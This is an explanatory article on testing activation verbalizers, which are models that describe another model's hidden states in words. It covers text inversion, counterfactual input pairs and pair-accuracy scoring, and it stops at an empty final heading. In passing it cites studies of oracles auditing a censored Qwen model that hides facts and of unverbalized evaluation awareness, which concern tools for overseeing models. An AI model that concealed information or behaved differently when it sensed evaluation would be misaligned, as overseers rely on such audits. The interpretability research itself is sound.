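# Counterfactual Input Pairs for Testing Whether Activation Decoders Read a Model's Hidden State

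## Reading hidden states in words, and where a correct answer can come from

A counterfactual input pair is a test for interpretability methods that use one language model to describe the inside of another in ordinary words. The pair consists of two texts that differ in one attribute, such as the country a sentence names, and match in everything else. The experimenter chose the difference and so knows beforehand how a correct description should change. The descriptions these methods produce are fluent and often right, but a right description is weak evidence that the method works. The describing model may have recovered the text that the other model was processing, or guessed.

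### Hidden states

A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta used in several of the experiments below, has 32 layers. Each layer revises the vector at every token position, using information from earlier positions and knowledge of the world stored in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or activation. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the tenth token depends only on the first ten tokens.

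Suppose the input is a sentence about a trip to the United States. The hidden state at its last token may record that the sentence mentions the United States, which is a stated fact that anyone can find in the text. The hidden state may also record something the sentence leaves out, such as the name of the American currency, which the model has supplied from its weights, or a guess that the writer is a foreigner. Researchers look inside the model to find these computed states, since they already have the text.

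A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to detect one property that the researcher picked in advance. A verbalizer, which is meant to reveal more, is a language model that receives hidden states from another model, the target model, and produces a description or an answer in words. The reading position is the token or tokens whose hidden states the verbalizer receives.

### How verbalizers work

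The simplest verbalizers, such as Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) and the similar SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024), need no training. In both, the experimenter runs the target model on the input, copies the hidden state at the last token, and then runs a second model on a short prompt such as "The name of the city is". Partway through that run, the experimenter replaces one of the second model's hidden states with the copy, and the remaining layers produce a continuation. If the two models are the same, those layers can process the copied vector unchanged. If they differ, the experimenter first fits an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) from one model's vectors to the other's. Nobody knows in advance which layer should receive the copy. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) describes the usual workaround for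 Patchscopes, which is to try every layer and count a success if any output contains the answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, that means 32 tries per question.

Other verbalizers learn from questions and answers. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt built the LatentQA dataset from synthetic conversations in which a system prompt (a standing instruction to the assistant) sets some trait, such as talking like a pirate. The verbalizer receives the target's hidden states from the conversation, along with a question like "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to answer correctly. The training answers come from a model that was given the system prompt.

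Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this recipe and gave the resulting verbalizers their name. The prompt to an activation oracle contains the number of the layer the hidden states came from, one placeholder token for each hidden state, and a question in plain language. At an early layer the oracle's own hidden state h at each placeholder becomes

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

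where v is the hidden state from the target and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. In words, the target's vector shrinks or stretches to the length of the oracle's own vector and then joins it by addition. Vectors from any layer therefore arrive at a comparable size. Training used about a million examples of three types. Some were the LatentQA questions about system prompts. Others were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets, for example whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle received the hidden states of a run of 1 to 20 tokens and had to write out the 1 to 20 tokens that came just before or just after that run.

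A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, works without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of models that train together. The verbalizer receives a single hidden state h and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only that description and outputs a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small, on the reasoning that a description from which one can rebuild the vector must hold much of what the vector held. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

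FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state and E is the mean over a large body of text. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model, and a raw copy writes nonsense when given a hidden state in place of a word. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm-up, in which the verbalizer learns to output summaries of the input text. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote these summaries from the text alone. It was instructed to describe what a language model predicting the next words must be "thinking about". The warm-up by itself brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

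### Three sources of a correct answer

Suppose a verbalizer receives a hidden state from the sentence about the trip to the United States. It is asked for the local currency and answers "the dollar".

Perhaps the target model retrieved the dollar from its weights while processing the sentence, and the verbalizer decoded that result from the hidden state. In that case, the answer comes from the target model's own computation, and the verbalizer has worked as intended.

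The hidden state may also have carried only the words "United States", and the verbalizer may have recovered those words and answered from them. This is text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (September 2026) calls it "the usual objection" to any method that reads activations in natural language. Jakkli and colleagues (2026) give an example from mathematical reasoning in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. Suppose an activation oracle reads the activation just after the words "modular arithmetic" and answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle may have detected uncertainty, or it may have recovered those two words and built a plausible sentence around them. Jakkli and colleagues add that text inversion confounds every technique that reads activations, and that where it explains the result, there is little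 reason to prefer the technique to a model that reads the text.

The remaining source is the verbalizer's own knowledge. A verbalizer is a language model, usually one that began as a copy of the target, and it has learned which currency Americans use. If text inversion recovers "United States", the verbalizer can use that knowledge to get to "dollar". It can also answer without using the hidden state, because the question is a cue and "the dollar" is a fair guess at any unknown currency. Jakkli and colleagues found this problem when they tested an activation oracle on subjects that Chinese models avoid. The target was a version of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, and the oracle was a fine-tuned copy of the same model. They asked what the target was hiding about the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and the Uyghur camps in Xinjiang. An ordinary copy of Qwen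 that read the transcript did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. The oracle disclosed censored facts more readily without a hidden state than with one. Three topics are a small sample, but they show that an oracle can give a knowledgeable answer about what a target is hiding without receiving anything from the target.

A subtler form of the same problem arises when the verbalizer uses the hidden state but draws an inference from it that the target did not. Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle work describes a target model that has picked up several clues about a user without combining them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to state users' nationalities could combine the clues itself. Its answer, "The user is Irish," would then be true and derived from the hidden state, but false as a report of what the target had concluded.

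The sources of a correct answer are hard to separate because a hidden state is a fixed function of the input text and the target's weights. Given the text, a second copy of the target can in principle recompute anything the target computed. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target therefore needs only the text, which it may be able to recover from the hidden state. Correct answers, however many, cannot by themselves show which source the verbalizer used if it could have produced all of them this way.

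### Answering without the hidden state

Li and colleagues checked how far this worry applies to earlier tests. They asked whether verbalizers convey "privileged" information, which one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by ordinary prompting. They used six fact-extraction tasks on which both the Patchscopes and LatentQA papers had reported results. Each item is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as United States, currency, dollar. The target processes text about the subject, and the verbalizer has to supply the object. An answer counts as correct if the object appears in the first 20 tokens of output.

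The control is a text-only baseline. The same model that serves as verbalizer receives the input text and the question as ordinary words, with no hidden state. If the task required privileged information, the baseline ought to do worse. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, and with the verbalizers' scores averaged over hidden states from layers 1 to 15, the results were these:

| Task | Questions | LatentQA-trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text-only baseline |
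|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Food and country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product and company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star and constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average of the six | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The trained verbalizer, which is given every hidden state of a layer, ties with a text-only baseline that is given none. On Ministral 8B, the baseline scored higher, with 0.68 against 0.61 for the trained verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

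The Patchscopes figure is less reliable than the other two. When Li and colleagues reran the method on Llama sequentially instead of across several processors, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, which they attributed to non-determinism. The figure also depends heavily on the many tries. With hidden states taken only from layer 15 and inserted at a single layer, Patchscopes scored between 0.06 and 0.16 on the six tasks.

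The trained verbalizer and the text-only baseline tie at 0.64 when every task counts equally, but that average gives 36 questions about food the same weight as 1,344 about athletes' positions. If every question counts equally, the verbalizer scores about 0.71 and the baseline 0.66. All of that lead comes from the two athlete tasks, where the verbalizer's advantage is statistically significant. On Ministral, the advantage shrinks to two points for positions and reverses for sports (0.78 against 0.83), so the method does not reliably produce it.

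The tie shows that a high score on these six tasks is expected whether or not a verbalizer reads anything the target computed, so such a score is not evidence that it does. The trained verbalizer may still have decoded "dollar" directly, while the baseline worked it out from the text. Li and colleagues still allow such tasks for the more limited purpose of detecting whether the target has discarded information about its input by a given layer.

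### Rebuilding the input first

The text-only baseline is given the input, whereas a verbalizer would have to extract it from the hidden states. Text inversion depends on this extraction, and work on GPT-2, a small older model, suggests that it is possible. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two different token sequences give the same sequence of last-layer hidden states. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 97.5 per cent of 200 ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2. They had the hidden state at every position and full access to the target's weights, and their search took about 27 seconds per token. A verbalizer has no such search procedure and often receives only one hidden state. The result therefore shows that the text can be recovered, but not whether a trained network can recover it in a single pass.

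Li and colleagues tested that directly, in two steps. They first trained a model, the inverter, to output the exact input text from layer-15 hidden states, using 8.8 million web passages from the MS MARCO collection. Then they ran the inverter on hidden states from the six fact-extraction tasks, which were not in its training data, and gave the rebuilt text and the question to a language model, the reader, which received no hidden states. If the two steps together score as well as a verbalizer, the hidden states carry the text clearly enough for inversion to explain the verbalizer's success.

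With the hidden states from all positions, the inverter was nearly perfect, scoring 95 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs up to 100. With only the last token's hidden state, the better of two inverters scored 13. In one error, it kept the structure and date of a phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 but changed the name to the Emirates Stadium.

The comparison with the trained verbalizer uses all positions. An unmodified Llama, reading the rebuilt text, matched or beat the verbalizer on currencies (0.82 against 0.79), foods (0.59 against 0.45), products (0.68 against 0.67) and constellations (0.42 against 0.41). It scored lower on athletes' positions (0.58 against 0.66) and athletes' sports (0.76 against 0.84). A second reader, which Li and colleagues had fine-tuned on the LatentQA questions with text in place of hidden states, scored lower than the verbalizer on three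 tasks, the two about athletes and products.

In the paper's own figures, the trained verbalizer still outperforms inversion on the athlete tasks when it is also confined to layer 15. This contradicts the paper's statement that inversion always wins under that restriction.

Bad reconstruction does not explain the shortfall, since the unmodified Llama scores within 0.01 of the same figures on all six tasks whether it reads the original text or the rebuilt one. One possible cause is the 20-token limit, which penalises a wordy model that is cut off before it reaches the answer. Li and colleagues mention this handicap, but the fine-tuned reader, which should have learned to answer as briefly as the verbalizer, did far worse on sports, at 0.39. The other possibility is that the hidden states contain information about athletes that the target had recalled and that a reader of the text recalls less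 reliably. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a difference of a few points on two tasks is weak evidence for either.

Inverting and then reading does about as well as Patchscopes, which uses one hidden state, so a poor reconstruction can still be good enough to answer from. With an unmodified reader, the better inverter did better than Patchscopes on currencies, foods and products but worse on the athlete tasks and constellations. Patchscopes had many tries in that comparison, and the inverter had one. When Patchscopes also had a single try, inversion did much better on five tasks and about the same on constellations.

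Using a different model as verbalizer may not rule out answers that come from the verbalizer's own knowledge, because two models trained on the public internet share most of the facts that these tasks cover. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's hidden states, accuracy on the six tasks dropped to between 0.00 and 0.20, though they concede that their training may have been inadequate. Later in the paper they take the more promising approach of giving the target knowledge about invented people that the verbalizer lacks.

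### How training encourages inversion

Activation oracles should be especially good at text inversion, because most of their training consists of it. Jakkli and colleagues count about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples as predicting nearby words. When the oracle has to predict the tokens before the reading position, those tokens are absent from its prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues made sure that they never overlap with the tokens whose hidden states it receives. The oracle can therefore reduce its error only by finding traces of earlier words that the target carried forward in the vector. It becomes skilled at this over hundreds of thousands of examples, and that skill will often be enough to produce a passable answer to a question about the target's reasoning.

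The other training tasks do little to discourage this. A film review's sentiment can be read from the review itself, and the answers to the system-prompt questions came from a model that had read the system prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues remark that supervised methods can only train on cases where researchers can find out what a hidden state encodes, and in these datasets they almost always find out from the text. Karvonen and colleagues still had good reason to use these tasks. Predicting nearby words needs no human labels and scales to any amount of text, and adding it to the training mixture, along with the classification tasks, improved results on their audits of models with secrets that no prompt contained. Those audits are the best evidence that oracles can go beyond inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a follow-up project, tries to construct training questions that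 an oracle cannot answer by inversion, and reports modest but significant reductions in vagueness and hallucination.

An NLA never trains on nearby-word prediction, but its objective can also reward repeating the input. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's lower layers, so if the description quoted the input, the reconstructor could process the quotation much as the target had processed the original and produce a similar hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this as a failure they had expected, and they observe a partial form of it, in which their NLAs sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word. The descriptions cannot reproduce the whole input in their set-up, because the training contexts are longer than the descriptions. They can still summarize it well, which is what the warm-up taught the verbalizer to do.

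The paper's main quantitative evidence that NLA descriptions are informative comes from five evaluations in which the researchers can anticipate what a hidden state encodes, such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it, and check whether the description contains it. Scores improve over training on three Claude models, though in some cases only slightly. On the classification evaluation, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent. The paper notes that a language model with the full input in its context "would likely attain a high score on all of these tasks". It therefore uses the evaluations to compare NLAs with one another, especially at different stages of training, and not to show that NLAs do something that reading the text could not. The evaluations are sound for that purpose, but they cannot show whether the gains come from better access to computed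 states or from better recovery of the context.

### When recovering the text is the aim

Text inversion has so far appeared here as a nuisance, but it is the whole purpose of AVPO, the method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026). An inverter receives the last token's hidden state and tries to reconstruct the source text without seeing a question. A separate question-answering model then answers from the reconstructed text alone. Li and colleagues built the same pipeline as a control.

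When an activation oracle gives a wrong answer, nobody can tell whether it failed to extract the information or mishandled it while composing its reply. A written reconstruction between these two steps lets a person inspect what was extracted. The design also keeps the question away from the model that handles the hidden state, which removes the most obvious cue for guessing. The inverter can still guess, however, because it is also a language model and can fill gaps with plausible words.

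AVPO first trains on plain reconstruction, then uses direct preference optimization, which shifts a model towards the better of two of its own outputs. An output counts as better if the rebuilt text supports correct answers about the gist and details of the source, and if its proper names and numbers match. Zhao and colleagues tested AVPO on 1,560 short texts of up to 64 tokens, from encyclopedia articles to tweets, with one question about gist and one about detail for each. On hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, AVPO scored 0.61 overall when Llama inverted them and 0.62 when the much smaller Qwen3-4B did. Among earlier methods, UAV, an adapter-based verbalizer, scored 0.49, LatentQA 0.48, an activation oracle 0.42, SelfIE 0.12 and Patchscopes 0.03. The model that judged the answers had also supplied the training rewards, which may have inflated AVPO's scores. More than a quarter of AVPO's outputs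 with Llama also consisted largely of repeated phrases. Still, Qwen3-4B's success on another model's hidden states suggests that the near-zero cross-model scores in Li and colleagues' experiment came more from the training than from any barrier between model families.

Recovering the input text is the right goal for some purposes. Someone who wants to know how much of a confidential document leaks through stored hidden states, or at which layer a detail of the input drops out, should reward the method that recovers the most text. The word "faithful" in the paper's title means faithful to the source text. By that standard, a verbalizer would get no credit for correctly reporting a suspicion or plan that the target model had formed but the text didn't state, and it could be penalized for inventing things. An auditor looking for suspicions and plans needs the opposite scoring. The dispute between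 AVPO and its critics is therefore more about what a verbalizer should recover from a hidden state than about facts. A verbalizer's score can't be interpreted without knowing whether it measures recovery of the source text or of the suspicions and plans the model formed.

The controls described so far are necessary for the auditor but not sufficient. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run with no activations. If accuracy falls in that run, the hidden state was contributing something, but perhaps only the input text. If a text-only baseline matches the verbalizer, the benchmark is uninformative, and how the verbalizer reached its answers remains unknown. If the baseline loses by a few points, as on the athlete questions, the format may be the reason.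 All these controls compare overall scores, but the doubt is about how each individual answer arose. Resolving it requires a test that gives different results depending on whether the answer came from the target's computed state, from recovered text, or from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

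## What a counterfactual pair rules out, and how to score it

A counterfactual pair can show that a verbalizer's answers depend on the hidden state as well as on the question. In its basic form, however, it cannot distinguish a verbalizer that reads something the target model computed from one that recovers the input text from the hidden state and works out the answer itself.

### The test in symbols

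Let x(a, c) be an input made up of an attribute value a and the rest of the text c, called the context. In "I am flying to Japan next month", a is "Japan". The target model turns the input into a hidden state h = f(x(a, c)), where f is determined by the model's weights and the chosen layer and reading position. The verbalizer V receives h and a question q and returns an answer V(h, q). The experimenter has a key y(a) that gives the correct answer for each attribute value.

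The two members of a pair share a context and have different attribute values, a₁ and a₂, chosen so that y(a₁) ≠ y(a₂). If the attribute values are "Japan" and "the United States" and the question asks for the local currency, the key holds "yen" and "dollar". The verbalizer answers the same question twice, once with h₁ and once with h₂, and passes the pair only if

V(h₁, q) = y(a₁) and V(h₂, q) = y(a₂).

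Pair accuracy is the share of pairs that the verbalizer passes. Item accuracy is the share of individual answers that are correct, with each pair counting as two items.

The definition requires the question to be worded identically for both members, since any difference could give the answer away. It also requires the reading position to be at or after the edited word, because the target's hidden states before that word are identical in the two runs and no verbalizer could tell them apart.

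The measure is older than verbalizers. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) discusses it as contrast set consistency, which researchers had used to test reading comprehension. In one example, a model must say which of two plant genera has more species, and then which has fewer. A model that has only learned to associate one of the names with the word "more" gets one question right and fails the pair.

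### Four verbalizers and one hundred pairs

Suppose an experimenter builds 100 pairs with a yes-or-no question, such that the right answer is "yes" for one member of each pair and "no" for the other. Four imaginary verbalizers take the test. One always answers "yes". One tosses a coin. One recovers the edited word from the hidden state 90 per cent of the time and answers from it, and is wrong whenever the recovery fails. The last reads a state that the target has computed, also with 90 per cent success. Their expected scores are these, if errors on the two members of a pair are independent:

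| Verbalizer | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Recovers the edited word | 90% | 81% |
| Reads a computed state | 90% | 81% |

The constant answerer and the coin-tosser have the same item accuracy but different pair accuracy. Both score far below the two verbalizers that use the hidden state.

The 25 per cent in the table is also the highest pair accuracy that any verbalizer can be expected to reach if it learns nothing about the attribute from the hidden state. Such a verbalizer has the same information in both runs, so it answers y(a₁) with the same probability p₁ in each, and y(a₂) with the same probability p₂. These are different answers to one question, so p₁ + p₂ cannot exceed 1, and the chance of answering correctly in both runs is p₁p₂, which is at most ¼. This bound holds even for a verbalizer that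 knows a great deal about currencies, or one that guesses "yen" because the sentence also mentions chopsticks. Pair accuracy reliably above 25 per cent therefore means that information about the attribute reached the verbalizer through the hidden state. With only 100 pairs, the score of a verbalizer that picks between the two answers at random has a standard error of about four points, so 30 per cent would be weak evidence.

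Constant answers are a practical problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles based on Qwen often default to "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy test, this kept accuracy at chance, even though the oracle's relative preference between "Yes" and "No" still carried a signal. The same thing happens with open questions. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, an oracle was asked for the answers to arithmetic problems that the target was about to solve, and it produced the same handful of numbers for every problem.

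*Lost with a Map (2026)* shows how much item accuracy can overstate the ability of a model with such a habit. It tested language models, not verbalizers, on pairs of twin dialogues, with a different value currently valid in each twin. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the valid value 43.4 per cent of the time but got both twins right for only 2.7 per cent of pairs. If the twins had been equally hard and the errors independent, it would have got both right for about 19 per cent of pairs.

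### What pair accuracy adds to item accuracy

The 81 per cent in the example assumes that errors are independent. Without that assumption, item accuracy determines only a range for pair accuracy, which Johnson and Marasović derive by counting. With n pairs and k correct answers among the 2n items, the number of pairs passed is at least k − n (or zero, if that is negative) and at most k/2, rounded down. A verbalizer with 180 of 200 items correct therefore passes between 80 and 90 pairs, while one with 100 correct passes between 0 and 50.

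Johnson and Marasović also ask where in this range a score falls. Their measure, relative consistency, is the share of all possible arrangements of the k correct answers over the items in which the pair score is no higher than the one observed. In a hypothetical test on 100 pairs, one model gets 65 per cent of items and 45 pairs correct, and a second gets 75 per cent of items and 55 pairs correct. The second model's relative consistency is only 37 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the first, because it gets slightly fewer pairs correct than expected from its item accuracy.

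A correlation expresses the same idea more directly. Let p₁ and p₂ now be the accuracies on the two members, and let φ be the correlation between being right on one and being right on the other. Then

pair accuracy = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If accuracy on each member is 90 per cent, this comes to 0.81 + 0.09φ. A positive φ means that errors tend to occur on both members of a pair, as would happen if some contexts made the hidden state hard to read regardless of the attribute. A negative φ means that the verbalizer tends to give both members the same answer, so that one is right and the other wrong. A verbalizer that always gives the same answer has a φ of −1, provided the "yes" member is listed first in half of the pairs.

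The value of reporting pair accuracy is debatable. Wang and Song (2026) conclude in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* that it mostly restates the two item accuracies, p₁ and p₂. They tested four language models as text classifiers, partly on film reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment. Pair accuracy was within 0.008 of the product p₁p₂ in every case. One model scored 0.955 on the original reviews and 0.920 on the edited ones, for a product of 0.879, and its pair accuracy was 0.877. They recommend comparing pair accuracy with the product and reporting the correlation.

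The correlation revealed a consistent weakness that the pair score had hidden. On pairs linking a hateful statement to a version with altered spelling, where the label should stay the same, φ reached 0.55 for a model called Hy4 Preview. The model was missing hateful statements about women together with their respelled variants. Pair accuracy exceeded the product by only 0.007 because errors were so rare that the square root in the formula was close to zero.

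These classifiers were accurate and had no strong default answer. Activation oracles often do have one, which can make their pair accuracy much lower than their item accuracy. Wang and Song's objection does hold in one respect. If an experimenter reports accuracy separately for the "yes" and "no" members, a constant answerer scores 100 per cent on one and 0 per cent on the other, so the pair score isn't needed to expose it. A verbalizer that follows the context is harder to catch this way, because it may say "yes" in half of the contexts and "no" in the rest, which gives it 50 per cent on both kinds of member but a pair accuracy of zero.

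### Why a pair cannot exclude text inversion

The verbalizer that recovers the edited word and the one that reads a computed state have identical scores in the table. More pairs or harder questions would not help in principle, because a verbalizer that recovers the prompt can recompute whatever the target computed. If g is the target's computation and R recovers the prompt from the hidden state h, then a verbalizer that outputs g(R(h)) always gives the same answer as one that reads the computed state perfectly, so no score can separate them.

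The argument depends on R existing, which requires the map from prompts to hidden states to be injective, meaning that different prompts never produce the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this holds with probability one for the usual kind of transformer, and that the last token's hidden state alone distinguishes all prompts up to the maximum length.

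Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's weights. Because a transformer consists of smooth operations, this function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different states, so the function is not zero everywhere, and the weights that give them the same state form a set of no volume. Random initialization therefore has probability zero of choosing such weights, and the paper shows that this probability stays at zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

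The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and weights drawn from a continuous distribution. Anyone can build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two words the same embedding, and the proof doesn't cover weights rounded to a few bits. But when Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, they found no collisions in any model or layer, and none in rounded versions of several models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, both above the collision threshold of one millionth.

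The theorem implies that the edit in a counterfactual pair always changes the hidden states at and after it. An experimenter therefore cannot argue that a verbalizer must have read a computed state because the edited word was no longer recoverable. Readers can easily infer more from the theorem than it supports.

It does not imply that a verbalizer can find R. Like the search that recovered prompts from GPT-2, the exact recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language (2026)* uses a more practical definition, under which a model is invertible if someone can actually find an inversion function. This is the sense that matters for verbalizers, and Li and colleagues' poor single-vector reconstructions suggest that current verbalizers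 cannot achieve exact inversion. But a verbalizer needs only one word to pass a pair, which is much less than exact inversion.

Injectivity also does not imply that the target has computed anything. The theorem holds at initialization, so even an untrained transformer preserves its entire input. Its hidden states would contain the premise "Japan" but not the conclusion "yen", because it has learned nothing about currencies.

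Two papers appear to conflict because they use the two different senses of "containing" information. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, missing information is not the cause. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, describes specific facts as largely absent from the hidden states that one NLA reads, because a simple linear probe recovers them about a third as well as it recovers the general topic. Dingeto means what a simple reader can extract, while the theorem concerns what exists in exact arithmetic. Tests of verbalizers measure extraction, so the theorem limits what a pair can prove but doesn't establish how close real verbalizers come to that limit.

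### Making inversion a worse explanation

Since a basic pair cannot exclude g(R(h)), stronger designs try to make it implausible or make it give the wrong answer.

- The experimenter can read hidden states some distance after the edited word, at words that are the same in both members, so that the verbalizer has to recover the edit from whatever later positions carried forward.
- The question can ask for something that the text implies and never states, so that recovering the edited word is only half the work.
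- The test can use inputs on which the target makes a mistake, with the target's wrong answer in the key. A verbalizer that recovers the text and reasons correctly will then score badly.
- The experimenter can leave the input alone and change the target's weights, for instance by teaching two copies of it different facts about the same invented person.

Distance and unstated answers make inversion harder without changing its result, so their effectiveness depends on how well the verbalizer can recover text and reason from it. Using the target's mistakes works only if the verbalizer would not make the same mistake, which is doubtful when it began as a copy of the target. The argument from determinism does not apply when the weights are changed, because both members of a pair then have the same prompt but different correct answers. A verbalizer that recovers the prompt perfectly, but nothing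 else, is therefore in the same position as the constant answerer and cannot pass more than 25 per cent of pairs.

### Controls

Pairs change the purpose of the no-activation control. Without a hidden state, the verbalizer receives the same input for both members of a pair, so we know without running the control that pair accuracy cannot exceed 25 per cent. The control is still useful for revealing the verbalizer's default answer. If the verbalizer answers "yes" to a question without a hidden state, a "yes" in the main experiment is weak evidence and a "no" is strong evidence.

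Leaving the vector out is a crude way to measure an oracle's default answer, since the oracle was trained on prompts that contain one and may behave differently without it. Hidden states from unrelated text are often a better choice. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read (2026)*, the target holds a hidden concept, and the negative control uses the target's hidden states while it answers questions such as "What is 15 times 27?". The concept should play no part in that computation, so an oracle that still names it is probably guessing or fabricating.

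When the inputs in a pair differ in a stated fact, the text-only baseline should be nearly perfect, and the pair tests only whether the attribute survived in the hidden state and whether the verbalizer could extract it. When they differ in a computed state, a high baseline means that a verbalizer able to recover the text could easily infer the state from it. A fair comparison also depends on how many token positions the verbalizer reads. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a test of whether oracles could explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with the last token's hidden state and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. The higher score beat Qwen3-8B reading the full text, so the number of positions can determine whether an oracle appears to outperform a text-only baseline.

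Swapping the two members' states guards against leaks from other parts of the verbalizer's prompt. If V received only h and q, presenting h₁ and then h₂ would settle the matter. But some set-ups also show the verbalizer an excerpt of the conversation, and that excerpt may differ between members. The experimenter therefore places h₂ in the prompt built for the first member and h₁ in the prompt built for the second. Answers that come from the hidden states change places. Answers that come from the prompt stay where they were. (The number of placeholder tokens can leak as well, since "the United States" is longer than "Japan". Reading the same number of positions in both members prevents this.)

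One can also keep the states fixed and score each answer against the correct value for a different input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this check to a set of fine-tuned models, each associated with one word that the verbalizer was supposed to mention. Most words rarely appeared in descriptions of the wrong model, but "book" and "song" appeared in many. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the cases where another word was correct. The high hit rates for the "book" and "song" models were thus largely due to the verbalizer's tendency to use those two common words.

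### The wording of the question

A failed pair may mean that the hidden state lacks the attribute, that the verbalizer cannot extract it, or that the verbalizer handles the question's phrasing badly. A positive control distinguishes a phrasing problem from the other two. It uses the same question, word for word, where the answer is known to be easy to read, usually because the reading position covers the text that states it. Even a verbalizer that can only do text inversion should succeed there.

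Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, shows how much can depend on phrasing. The target, Qwen3-8B, answered a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. For the positive control, an activation oracle received the hidden states from a span beginning with the words in which the model gave its recommendation, in 16 runs that recommended walking. Jo varied only the question:

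| Question to the oracle | Correct |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

An experimenter who tried only the open question would have concluded that the oracle could not read the recommendation, when it could in most runs. Jo suggests that questions with a choice of answers are closer to the oracle's training data, which included many yes-or-no questions.

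The closed question also makes guessing easier, so its higher score needs a separate check. On hidden states from eight prompts on unrelated topics, such as philosophy and recipes, the oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 usable answers. This default was the wrong answer in the positive control, so 11 of 16 is well above what the default alone would produce. The same default means that "drive" answers provide almost no evidence. In six runs where the target recommended driving, the oracle scored three out of six on the positive control, which doesn't show whether it had read anything from the hidden states.

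The order of the options in a closed question may matter too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* asks an oracle whether the target believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", repeats the question with the options reversed, and averages the oracle's preference over both versions. An experimenter with several wordings should choose one using the positive control and keep it for the test pairs. Trying every wording on the test pairs and reporting the best result would inflate the score, much as Patchscopes gains from its many tries.

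Jo's main experiment also shows why text inversion is hard to rule out. Just before the target gave its recommendation, the oracle output "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six in which the target went on to recommend driving. Jo argues that the oracle was not recovering text, since it still output "walk" for five of eight spans that contained "drive" or "driving" and not "walk". This is evidence against simple copying from the span. But the oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B nearly always recommends walking in answer to this question. An oracle that recovered the gist of the question and answered it independently would also output "walk", even where the target ended up recommending driving. The target's mistake therefore can't distinguish reading the target's hidden state from text inversion, because the oracle is likely to make the same mistake.

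### Scoring free-text descriptions

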